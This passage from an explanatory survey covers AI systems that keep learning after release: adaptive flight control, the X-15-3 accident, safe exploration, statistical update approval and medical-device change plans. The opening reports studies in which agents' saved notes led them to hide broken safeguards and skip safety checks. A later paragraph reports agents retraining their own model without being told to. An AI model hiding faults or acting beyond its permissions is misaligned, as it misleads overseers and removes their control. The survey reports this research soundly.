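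A model acting as judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at a median of 9. One chore was deleting an old to-do file, while one later task was sending $1.2 million in payments, some of it to an unverified account.

The user's instruction might excuse some of the actions in the first row, because "You don't need to keep asking me" can reasonably mean that the user never wants to confirm anything again. But the same notes also led agents to skip safety checks that they could have run without bothering anyone. In the last three rows, nobody had asked the agent to change its general approach to testing. It had made a correct repair ten times and recorded it as a rule.

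Complete transcripts of the earlier sessions usually did less harm than notes. Sonnet 5, for example, hid only 1% of the broken safeguards when it had transcripts. This fits Al-Tawaha and colleagues' finding on summaries, since shortening a record can remove the conditions under which it was true. But when agents worked through a batch of approved decisions that included one harmful item, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time whether it had transcripts or notes. Inspecting the notes isn't a reliable safeguard either, because how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how the agent behaved.

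Liang and colleagues tested mostly one family of models, in brief, scripted situations designed to reveal harm. The agents also received their notes automatically, while an agent in real use might never retrieve the relevant one. The results are still hard to dismiss, because the same models rarely made most of these mistakes without notes. They also suggest that greater ability alone does not protect a model. The newer Sonnet and Opus models gained more from cheating rules than the older ones did, although Fable 5, the strongest model tested, hardly changed.

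### Keeping safety training through further training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later training on harmless material can undo some of that training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues investigated which harmless examples weaken refusals most in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They measured the size of each example's gradient, which is how strongly the example pushes on the model's weights. In the mail filter, an example pushes harder the further its score is from its target.

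Bach and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 harmless examples each. The original model complied with 2.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, it complied with 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random selection and 5.8% for examples with gradients near the middle of the range. The worst examples tended to require very short answers, which clashed with the model's usual long explanations. Bach and colleagues think such examples pull the model back toward its behaviour before safety training. Their measurements support this, though they found a modest link to the direction of the weight changes.

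They then trained three models on four subjects in succession: general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
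| O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks apart | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Examples with middling gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Selecting examples with middling gradients worked best on all three models and reduced their average performance on the new subjects little or not at all. But it required 51% more computation, and Llama still complied with a far higher share of harmful requests than its initial 3.2%. EWC halved Qwen2.5's rate of harmful compliance but barely helped Llama, which did slightly worse on a second, broader safety test with EWC than with ordinary training. A penalty that protects the weights used for a particular skill may not protect the ones used for refusals.

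Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, protect refusals more directly. They record the signals that harmful prompts produce inside a safe model. During later training, they remove the part of each weight change that would alter the model's response to those signals. The same method works exactly in the two-weight filter. Each correction for the newsletter is a multiple of (1, 1). Removing the part that affects the old junk message, (1, 0), leaves a change in w₂ alone. The weights then go straight from (1, 0) to (1, −1), so the filter learns about the newsletter while the junk message's score stays the same.

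Peng and colleagues argue that this isn't enough in a deep network. If a layer multiplies an incoming signal h by weights W, then a small change in its output is roughly

W × (change in h) + (change in W) × h

Holding the weights W fixed in only some layers does not prevent changes in the internal signals those layers receive, because training can still alter the other layers. The method therefore also penalises changes in the signals most closely tied to refusing. In the reported tests on four models, it led to fewer harmful responses than rival methods, with little loss of accuracy on the new tasks. The protection is based on a collection of known harmful prompts, so it is least certain for requests that produce quite different signals.

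Both methods also work only if whoever runs the training chooses to use them. The security company Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments in which coding agents doing routine maintenance retrained the model they ran on, although nobody had told them to train anything.

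## Robots and aircraft that adapt in use

A physical system's mistakes take effect at once, and some of them are permanent. After a bad update, a robot's operator can restore the previous weights as quickly as a chatbot's operator can. This stops further harm from the update, but it doesn't heal a patient whose wrist the robot has already broken. A system that learns in use also makes many of its mistakes early, before it has learned to avoid them.

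Engineers have worked on machines that adapt in use since the 1950s, under the name of adaptive control. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, quote a 1957 definition of an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters "in the direction of better performance". Mitchell's definition, which came forty years later, is similar. But a pilot also needs to know that the aircraft will stay under control while the system adjusts, so the field came to concentrate on proofs of stability.

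### A robot that learns to balance

Take a two-wheeled robot that has to keep itself upright. Let x be its lean in degrees and x′ the rate at which the lean is changing. In a much simplified version,

x′ = ax + u

where u is the correction from the motors. The number a describes how fast a lean grows by itself. It depends on the load, which the robot doesn't know. The controller sets

u = −kx + r

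where r is the operator's command and k, the gain, is how hard the robot corrects a lean. The designers want the robot to respond like a reference model, an imaginary robot with a lean of x_m that behaves well:

x_m′ = −c·x_m + r

Here c is positive, so the imaginary robot returns to upright when there is no command. If the designers knew a, they could set k to a + c and the real robot would respond in the same way. Since they don't, the robot adjusts k as it goes:

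e = x − x_m

k′ = γex

The error e is the difference between the robot's behavior and the model's, and γ is a positive constant that sets the speed of learning. This rule is almost the same as the mail filter's correction rule, which multiplies a constant by an input and an error.

To see why it works, write k* for the ideal gain, a + c. Subtracting the model's equation from the robot's gives

e′ = −ce − (k − k*)x

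Now combine the two things that are wrong, the error in the lean and the error in the gain, into one quantity:

V = ½e² + (k − k*)² / 2γ

Its rate of change is

V′ = e·e′ + (k − k*)k′/γ = −ce² − (k − k*)xe + (k − k*)ex = −ce²

This learning rule makes the terms containing the unknown k* cancel, which is why it is used. V's rate of change, −ce², is never positive, so V never grows. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. V also can't fall below zero, so the total of e² over all time is at most V's starting value divided by c. If the command stays within limits, the rate at which e² changes is limited too. Since its total is finite, e² must then shrink to zero. The robot therefore eventually moves like the model, whatever it is carrying.

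### What the proof leaves out

Suppose a is 1 and c is 2, so the ideal gain is 3. The gain starts at 0, the operator wants the robot to stand still, and somebody nudges it into a lean of 1 degree. The equations then have an exact solution.

| Learning speed γ | Largest lean | Final gain k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41° | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.05° | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.005° | 11.0 |

The error shrinks to zero in every row, as the proof guarantees, but the gain never settles at 3. Once the robot is upright, x is zero and the robot has no error left to learn from. If the operator kept commanding it to lean, the error would persist until k was correct, so the robot would find the right gain. Control engineers call the requirement for such continued input persistent excitation. A robot can therefore pass every balance test without learning the gain its designers would have chosen.

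The lean also grows before it shrinks. With γ at 1, the proof guarantees only that the error stays below 3.2 degrees, so it doesn't rule out a fall if the robot falls over at 3 degrees.

Faster learning looks better in the table because the robot hardly leans any further, but the equations assume that the motors respond instantly. If each correction arrives a fifth of a second late, any fixed gain above about 7.2 makes the robot rock back and forth in ever larger swings, and the fastest learner's final gain is 11. When the robot is meant to stand still, k′ is γx², which is never negative, so the rocking raises the gain further.

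Slow learning can reach the same point in a different way. If a vibration that the controller can't remove keeps the average of x² at 0.01, and γ is 1, the gain rises by 0.01 a second, from 2.4 to 7.2 in eight minutes.

Every physical system has fast behaviour that its designers' equations omit, such as the bending of a wing. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that, in the leading adaptive controllers of the time, a steady disturbance of any frequency, or a command that oscillates at certain frequencies, could drive the gain up without limit until it set off this unmodelled behaviour. They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence on real machines.

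Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of remedy. One is to vary the commands enough for the controller to keep learning the right values, though Rohrs and colleagues warned that this was no "panacea" and that the wrong sort of variation could itself cause instability. The other is to change the learning rule, commonly by making the gain leak slowly back toward a safe value so that small disturbances can't push it up forever. With this change, the error may no longer shrink all the way to zero.

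Adaptive controllers are also harder to test. For a fixed controller, engineers calculate how much the gain can rise before the system becomes unstable. The slow balancing robot, with its gain frozen at 2.4, could triple that gain, a comfortable margin. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007), Zachary Dydek points out that the standard tools don't apply while a controller is still adapting. He proposes numerical substitutes because adaptation is most active in demanding manoeuvres, when an aircraft is also most likely to meet large disturbances.

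### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. The third of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. The aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

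The X-15 was a strong candidate for adaptive control because its tail surfaces had a powerful effect in dense air and almost none at the edge of space. The MH-96 controller compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller kept raising the gain until the tail surfaces began to tremble on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the trembling exceeded a set level. Pilots found the aircraft with the MH-96 better than the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, especially during reentry.

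The method had no stability proof. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that an early gradient rule for adjusting gains could become unstable if adjustments lagged behind errors. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, dates the first designs based on Lyapunov functions to about 1966, five years after the MH-96's first flight on the X-15.

NASA's 1971 report also lists faults that engineers had seen before the accident. Electrical noise or a sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain at the wrong moment, and slack in the mechanical linkages could leave it too high. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so a large demand in pitch could leave nothing for roll, which had made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. The controller monitored a trembling as its measure of how close it was to instability. On those flights a strong, slow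 signal hid the trembling, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct Adams's last flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Adams reported two malfunction lights. The ground controller acknowledged them and kept telling him he was in good shape. The aircraft drifted slowly sideways while he carried out planned manoeuvres. He had switched his main attitude instrument to a special mode, and later seems to have read it as if it were in normal mode.

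Just under four minutes after launch, Adams radioed that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and within another 17 seconds the aircraft was breaking up.

The controller did not start this sequence. Barshi and colleagues blame the electrical fault on management, which had not required tests of the experiment under flight conditions. NASA (2015) adds that the equipment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and that designers assumed it would work higher up. Barshi and colleagues also fault the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams to the danger. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by calling it off at the first clear signs of trouble.

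They class the MH-96 as a contributing factor. They think loads from the swinging tail surfaces destroyed the aircraft, and that these loads would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the controller when he changed to manual control, as the procedure required. NASA's 1971 report differs slightly, saying that the loss of control let the motions left over from the spin continue until they overstressed the structure. On either account, the aircraft had survived the spin, and the controller then hindered its recovery.

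In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) asked whether a better adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, gives details of the simulation. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. With a reconstruction of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path, spun and developed the oscillation. It completed the flight when they used a modern controller based on a Lyapunov function.

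They write that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. The simulation cannot support such a broad claim. The 80% loss is an assumption, and the real electrical disturbance stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, although the real one did, and the simulation leaves out the misread instrument and the ground controller. The result does show that a controller designed with proofs in mind can cope with a severe fault of the kind its designers allowed for.

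The new controller also needed more information. One advantage NASA had listed for the MH-96 was that designing it did not require accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The new controller starts from fixed gains calculated for many points along the flight, measures more of the aircraft's motion, and accounts for how far the tail surfaces can move. Much of its extra safety probably comes from what its designers knew before take-off.

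### Limits on a learner's experiments

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that controlling an uncertain system involves two tasks, which Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise as probing and caution. Without probing, a controller may not learn enough about the system to perform well, but probing too boldly may cause it to lose control. The corresponding problem in reinforcement learning is safe exploration, or trying unfamiliar actions while keeping the chance of serious harm acceptably low.

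Trial and error can't establish that chance by itself. Suppose a hospital will accept a 1% risk of a serious accident while a robot takes 10,000 exploratory actions. Each action can then carry a risk of about one in a million. To be 95% confident that the risk is that low, the hospital would need about three million trials without an accident, far more than the robot is meant to perform. Some knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as the laws of motion, tests on the brakes or a simulator.

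A shield uses such knowledge to block unsafe actions. It is a separate program between the learner and the motors, and it lets an action through only if the robot could still avoid harm afterwards. For a delivery robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking rate b, a simple shield could use

stopping distance = vt + v²/2b

Suppose the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and is travelling at 1.5 metres per second toward a bed 1.6 metres away. It needs 1.43 metres to stop. If the learner proposes speeding up to 1.8 metres per second, the robot would need 1.98 metres, so the shield blocks the action. The learner can still try any action that leaves enough room to stop.

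The shield requires advance information about what counts as harm, where the obstacles are and how the robot will respond in the worst case. If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 2.55 metres to stop from its present speed. A shield set for a dry floor would let it hit the bed. To protect people, the shield also needs a limit on how fast they might step into the robot's path. Cautious assumptions make the robot safer, but if they are too cautious it may hardly move.

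A shield also affects what the system learns. If the learner proposes speeding up, the shield makes the robot brake instead, and the robot's records show only the proposed action, training will link the good results of braking to speeding up. If training never penalizes blocked proposals, the learner may keep making them and become dangerous once the shield is removed.

The other approach lets the learner act freely most of the time but keeps in reserve a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. A monitor hands control to this backup when the system gets too close to a state from which it could not recover. Engineers therefore have to know the point where recovery becomes impossible, how long the handover takes and how much power the backup will have.

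Suppose the balancing robot's motors can make a correction of at most 5. If the robot leans more than 5 degrees, ax is greater than 5 and no controller can bring it back. If the handover takes a fifth of a second, and the learner might spend that time pushing at full power in the wrong direction, the backup has to take over before the lean reaches about 3.2 degrees. These limits hold only if the motors are healthy. After an 80% loss of power, like the one in the X-15 simulation, the robot cannot recover from a lean of more than 1 degree, so a monitor still set to 3.2 degrees will act too late.

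The X-15-3 had something like a backup, since Adams could have turned off the MH-96 and still had a mechanical link to the tail. But he had to remember to do this in an emergency, with faulty instruments and a very heavy workload. An automatic monitor doesn't rely on the pilot's memory, though it may depend on the same faulty sensors.

NASA took a more conservative approach for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller provides the baseline control, and an adaptive part raises the gain if the rocket strays too far from its path and lowers it if unwanted oscillations appear. NASA (2015) describes 2013 tests of the software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories resembling the rocket's. To support the design, it cites a review of launch failures between 1990 and 2002, which found that better guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated over 40% of the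 failures that began with some other malfunction. That figure covers much more than adaptation, so it is an upper limit on what the adaptive part could have contributed.

### From simulation to real work

A robot can make its early mistakes in a simulator, where they harm nobody. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, mentions an earlier system that used over 580,000 real grasps to learn to pick things up. Behdin and colleagues cite later work that cut the number of real samples to 5,000. If one grasp in 10,000 broke something, the first approach would cause about 58 breakages and the second would most likely cause none.

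But a method that works in a simulator can fail on the real machine. Behdin and colleagues list several reasons. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to model exactly, camera images differ from rendered ones, and real sensors and motors have delays and noise. Parts also wear, so a simulator that matched the robot when it was new may not match it a year later. In the balancing robot example, the fastest of the three learners performs best in a simulator without delays, but on a real robot with a delay of a fifth of a second, it is the only one that makes the robot shake until it falls over.

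One response is to randomly vary the simulator's friction, delays and lighting so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. This works only if the range includes the conditions the robot will meet. Behdin and colleagues object that such methods still try to close the gap between simulation and reality before release.

In November 2025, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence published a prominent example, *π∗0.6* (2025). The paper describes a model of the same name that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and a training method called RECAP. *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on training such robots, describes the steps of the method. Developers collect records of the robot at work, including its failures, along with demonstrations by people. They train a second model to estimate, at any point in a task, how well the task is likely to turn out. They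 then label each recorded action by whether it did better than expected, and train the robot's model on all the actions with their labels. In use, the robot's model takes the "better than expected" label as input and produces an action to match.

For example, if grasping the collar raises the robot's estimated chance of folding a shirt properly from 60% to 75%, that action gets a good label. If dragging a sleeve lowers the chance to 40%, that action gets a bad label. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts, which it couldn't do if it only copied successes.

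Physical Intelligence reported that on some of its hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The 2026 review gives a larger improvement for folding laundry, from 60% success with demonstrations alone to over 90% after several rounds of practice, which would cut failures from 40 in 100 to fewer than 10. This figure deserves some caution because the review describes RECAP as discarding failed attempts, while the other two papers do not. Even at 90% success, a robot that handles 200 items a day would fail on up to 20 of them, which may be tolerable for shirts but not for medicines.

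*ExToken* classifies RECAP as offline learning, so the model trains on stored records rather than while it acts. Developers can repeat the process with newly collected experience, so the robot improves between versions, as Cursor's coding models do. The MH-96, by contrast, changed its gains continually in flight, and nobody could have checked each change before it affected the tail.

When a robot learns in stages, its developers can test each version before releasing it, but a robot that behaves dangerously will keep doing so until the next version arrives. Retraining can also make a robot worse at tasks it had already learned, as happened in the replay tests on robot models of this type.

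*Physical AI* (October 2026), a book-length survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes a similar division. It discusses turning deployment experience into lasting abilities alongside the pre-training and post-training of robot models, and covers real-time control and recovery separately. It also treats fleet-wide updates as a problem of software and hardware compatibility, since a version that works on a new robot may not suit one with worn joints.

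The survey also lists the difficulty of learning from operation without concealing hardware drift. Suppose the balancing robot's motors lose half their strength. A learner that doubles k can keep the robot standing exactly as before, so measures of its balance don't reveal the loss. But the largest lean from which it can recover has fallen from 5 degrees to 2.5. X-15 pilots had a similar problem. NASA's 1971 report says that they generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the adaptive gain made up for the loss. An operator who wants a warning has to monitor the gain as well as the robot's performance, and investigate when the gain rises but performance stays the same.

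## Deciding whether an update may take effect

Monitoring a robot's gain reveals a problem only after the robot has changed. If a system learns in separate steps, its operator can also test each update before it takes effect. Mitchell's 2006 definition requires a system to improve "reliably", and a statistical test can quantify that reliability. The operator usually keeps the old version unless the evidence for the new one is strong enough.

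### A limit on harm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a way to do this, which they published in its final form in 2019. The user of a learning algorithm defines a harm, sets a limit on it and chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance of getting a version that breaks the limit. The algorithm's designer then has to ensure that

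Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the version the algorithm produces from it, and g is the harm this version would cause minus the limit. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

Their algorithms split the data in two. They use one part to choose a candidate and the other to calculate a cautious upper estimate of its harm. If the estimate is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator keeps the old system.

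The split matters because a candidate can look safe by luck. Suppose a developer tries 50 candidates on the same 1,000 cases, and each has a true harm rate of 5%. The best candidate will typically show a rate of about 3.5%, but its expected rate on fresh cases is still 5%.

For the upper estimate, Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which for a harm that either happens or doesn't gives

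upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of test cases. Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% of its robot's deliveries to be late and sets δ at 0.05. In tests of an update, 2% of deliveries are late.

| Test deliveries | Late | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% + 3.9% = 5.9% | Keep the old version |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2% + 2.7% = 4.7% | Accept the update |

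The update passes with at least 1,665 test deliveries. A refusal therefore shows only that the evidence is too weak, not that the update is harmful. Even with 2,000 deliveries, an update whose true rate is 2% would pass only about four times in five, because the observed rate varies by chance.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it holds for any pattern of outcomes within a known range. With an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, the upper bound for 20 late deliveries in 1,000 is about 2.9%, so the hospital could have accepted the update after the smaller test. Thomas and colleagues also allow approximate methods, such as Student's t-test, when data are scarce. They call the resulting algorithms quasi-Seldonian because the guarantee then depends on assumptions that may not hold. The hospital should choose its method before it sees the results, because otherwise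 it could pick whichever one would allow the update.

With δ at 5%, at most 5% of the updates that break the limit will pass, but a much larger share of the updates that pass may break the limit. If 95 of every 100 proposed updates break it, nearly five of them could pass on average, along with four of the five good ones, so more than half of the accepted updates would break the limit. The test therefore works best when most of a developer's proposals are already good.

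### What happened in the trials

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before meals, and the harm was any increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the existing policy. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. It could improve on the existing policy with three to six months of data.

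They also predicted the university grades of 43,303 real students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two versions of the new algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

The insulin result shows why a penalty in the reward is a weaker safeguard than a test. A penalty needs a weight, and nobody can tell from the weight alone how much harm will remain, as Meta found with heart reactions. A test can use a limit in units that a hospital manager understands, such as 5% late deliveries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and safety test to language models that train on people's preferences.

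Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not cover harms the user never considered. A test for late deliveries would not reveal that the robot had started to frighten patients. Their guarantee, like Valiant's, assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future use. Suppose 1% of the robot's deliveries are late by day and 11% at night. If a tenth of the test deliveries are at night, 2% of all test deliveries are late and the update passes. If the hospital later makes half of its deliveries at night, 6% will be late. A larger test would not have helped, because it would only have measured the 2% rate more precisely.

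### Twenty updates instead of one

A 5% risk of a wrong approval may be acceptable once, but it adds up. If a developer proposes 20 harmful updates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, then the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. Cursor's Composer, at its fastest rate of one version every five hours, would reach 20 updates in about four days. The 64% is a worst case, since it assumes that every proposal is harmful. With four harmful proposals among the 20, the figure is 19%.

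One remedy is to divide δ among the tests. If each of the 20 tests uses 0.0025 instead of 0.05, the chance of any wrong approval is at most 5%. In the hospital example, this raises the number of test deliveries needed per update from 1,665 to 3,329, so making δ 20 times smaller only doubles the data needed. However, the hospital has to know in advance how many updates there will be.

Performance can also decline even when every test result is correct. Suppose a rule allows a new version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the current one. Ten updates that each meet this rule can lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. Larger tests don't prevent this, because each version is compared only with the one before it.

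Allowing a small loss is still reasonable in many cases. A new version might be cheaper, faster or easier to understand, and proving it is also more accurate could take years. Drug regulators make the same allowance when they require a new drug only to be about as good as an existing one. If each new drug is compared with the last, quality can gradually fall, which medical statisticians call bio-creep.

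### Bio-creep in software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

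In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated with each update, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The researchers compared several approval rules over 200 time points and repeated the simulation 50 times.

When each proposed update only had to be acceptable compared with the latest version, about nine were approved. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Of 1,000 patients with the condition, the software would miss 285 instead of 212.

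An alternative is to compare every proposal with the original version. This prevented most of the decline in that simulation but worked badly in another, in which proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately got worse and better. Once the software had improved, almost any proposal looked acceptable next to the weak original, so the rule allowed later versions that lost the gains.

Feng and colleagues address this problem by comparing each proposed update with every version approved so far. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window.

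The table gives sensitivity under each rule. The last column is the average over an entire simulation in which the manufacturer kept retraining a model on a growing dataset.

| Approval rule | Proposals get steadily worse: at the end | Proposals get better and worse: at the end | More and more data: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
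| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error allowance | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The remedy performed close to the best rule in both of the first two simulations, and neither simple comparison did so in both. In the simulation shown in the last column, all the rules that allowed updates ended at about 95%, but the cautious ones, including the remedy, took longer to get there, so patients had a less sensitive test in the meantime. Approving everything was best when nearly every proposal was an improvement, but nobody could have known in advance that they would be.

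Feng and colleagues also propose a more lenient version, which restores some of the allowance when an update proves better than the last proven improvement. Approval alone doesn't restore any, because a company could then gain allowance by switching back and forth between two models of similar quality. Companies may have reasons to make such switches. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have changed products to make comparison harder for competitors or to extend a patent.

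The remedies assume that a better model stays better. When the best model kept changing in a simulation, the main remedy approved versions that happened to look good at the time, and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, against 77% for never updating. The end of the run was an unfavorable point for the comparison, but average sensitivity over the whole run was also lower, at 69% against 71%. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking of models is fairly stable before using either method. They also suggest having experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

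### Monitoring after the update

Any test before release can be wrong or out of date, so the operator also has to watch what happens afterwards. The hospital might check deliveries in batches of 500 and raise an alarm if 20 or more in a batch are late. If the true rate of late deliveries is 2%, about 0.3% of batches will trigger the alarm by chance. If the rate has risen to 6%, about 2% of batches will fail to trigger it.

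Monitoring repeats a test many times, so errors add up here too. Over 100 batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets harm continue longer.

A wrong diagnosis may take much longer to discover than a late delivery. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer from the company GRAIL, which was judging the test's accuracy by whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months. If such a test is given to 500 patients a month and an update makes it wrong about an extra 4% of them, it will make 20 more errors a month, or 600 before the first group's results are complete. An operator can look for earlier signs, such as a change in the share of positive results, but a healthier group of patients could cause the same change.

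Test results are also likely to change what doctors and patients do, which can make the test's true accuracy impossible to measure, as Feng and colleagues point out. For example, if a negative result persuades a doctor not to order a scan, a cancer that the scan would have found never counts as an error.

### Why going back may not work

Rollback means restoring an earlier version. It can be quick for a system with fixed versions, as it was for the flattering version of ChatGPT. But it restores only the software, and performance also depends on the data the software receives and the people who use it.

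Changes in the data can make the old version perform worse than it once did. For example, restoring the 2016 phishing detector in 2019 after a bad update would not have brought back its old catch rate.

Users can have the same effect. In an invented example, software checks brain scans for strokes, and doctors recheck the scans it clears. At first they find three-quarters of the strokes it misses. An update then makes the software so much better that the doctors start to rely on it, and they find only a quarter of the strokes it misses.

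| Of 100 strokes | Found by the software | Then found by doctors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, careful doctors | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| New version, less careful doctors | 92 | 2 | 6 |
| Old version restored, less careful doctors | 80 | 5 | 15 |

The hospital sees missed strokes rise from five to six and goes back to the old version, which raises them to 15. The old version's test results were correct, but they came from a hospital where doctors still checked carefully.

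Rollback can also be incomplete. An agent that has learned from its notes to grant unreasonable refunds will still have those notes after its operator restores the old weights. The operator would have to save the weights, notes, tools and instructions together, and decide what to do about useful notes written after the save. Rollback also doesn't undo actions outside the system, such as refunds already paid.

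An operator could run the old version in the background on current inputs, without letting it act, to measure the effect that changes in the data have had on it. This would have revealed the phishing detector's decline. It would not reveal how doctors would behave if they had to depend on the old version again, so the hospital would also need to warn them to check more scans.

### Change control plans for medical devices

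The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the FDA had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and that each update needed a separate review. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get a set of future changes approved along with the device.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance from August of that year, recommends that a plan contain:

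- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, the manufacturer must define acceptance criteria for the methods in advance. Once the FDA has accepted a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission for each. The guidance covers all three of the FDA's main review routes, including the one for devices similar to those already on sale. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

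*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such plans, 15 of them in radiology. These figures predate the 2025 guidance, so they are weak evidence of how manufacturers have responded to it.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The update was made under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and for subgroups of patients it could not perform worse than the previous version by more than a set margin. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

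This combination includes the usual separation of training and test data. Its fixed targets also prevent a long series of small losses from lowering the minimum acceptable performance, and the comparison with the previous version helps to protect later gains. But if the manufacturer made 20 such updates, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the errors would still add up. A plan limits that total only if it includes an allowance like Feng and colleagues'.

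A plan also depends on the manufacturer's foresight, so it suits retraining on scans from more hospitals better than a change that nobody expected to need. Although the white paper expresses hope that plans will help with surgical software that learns continuously, Fibresolve remained a locked device between updates.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or as a safety component in a medical device, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

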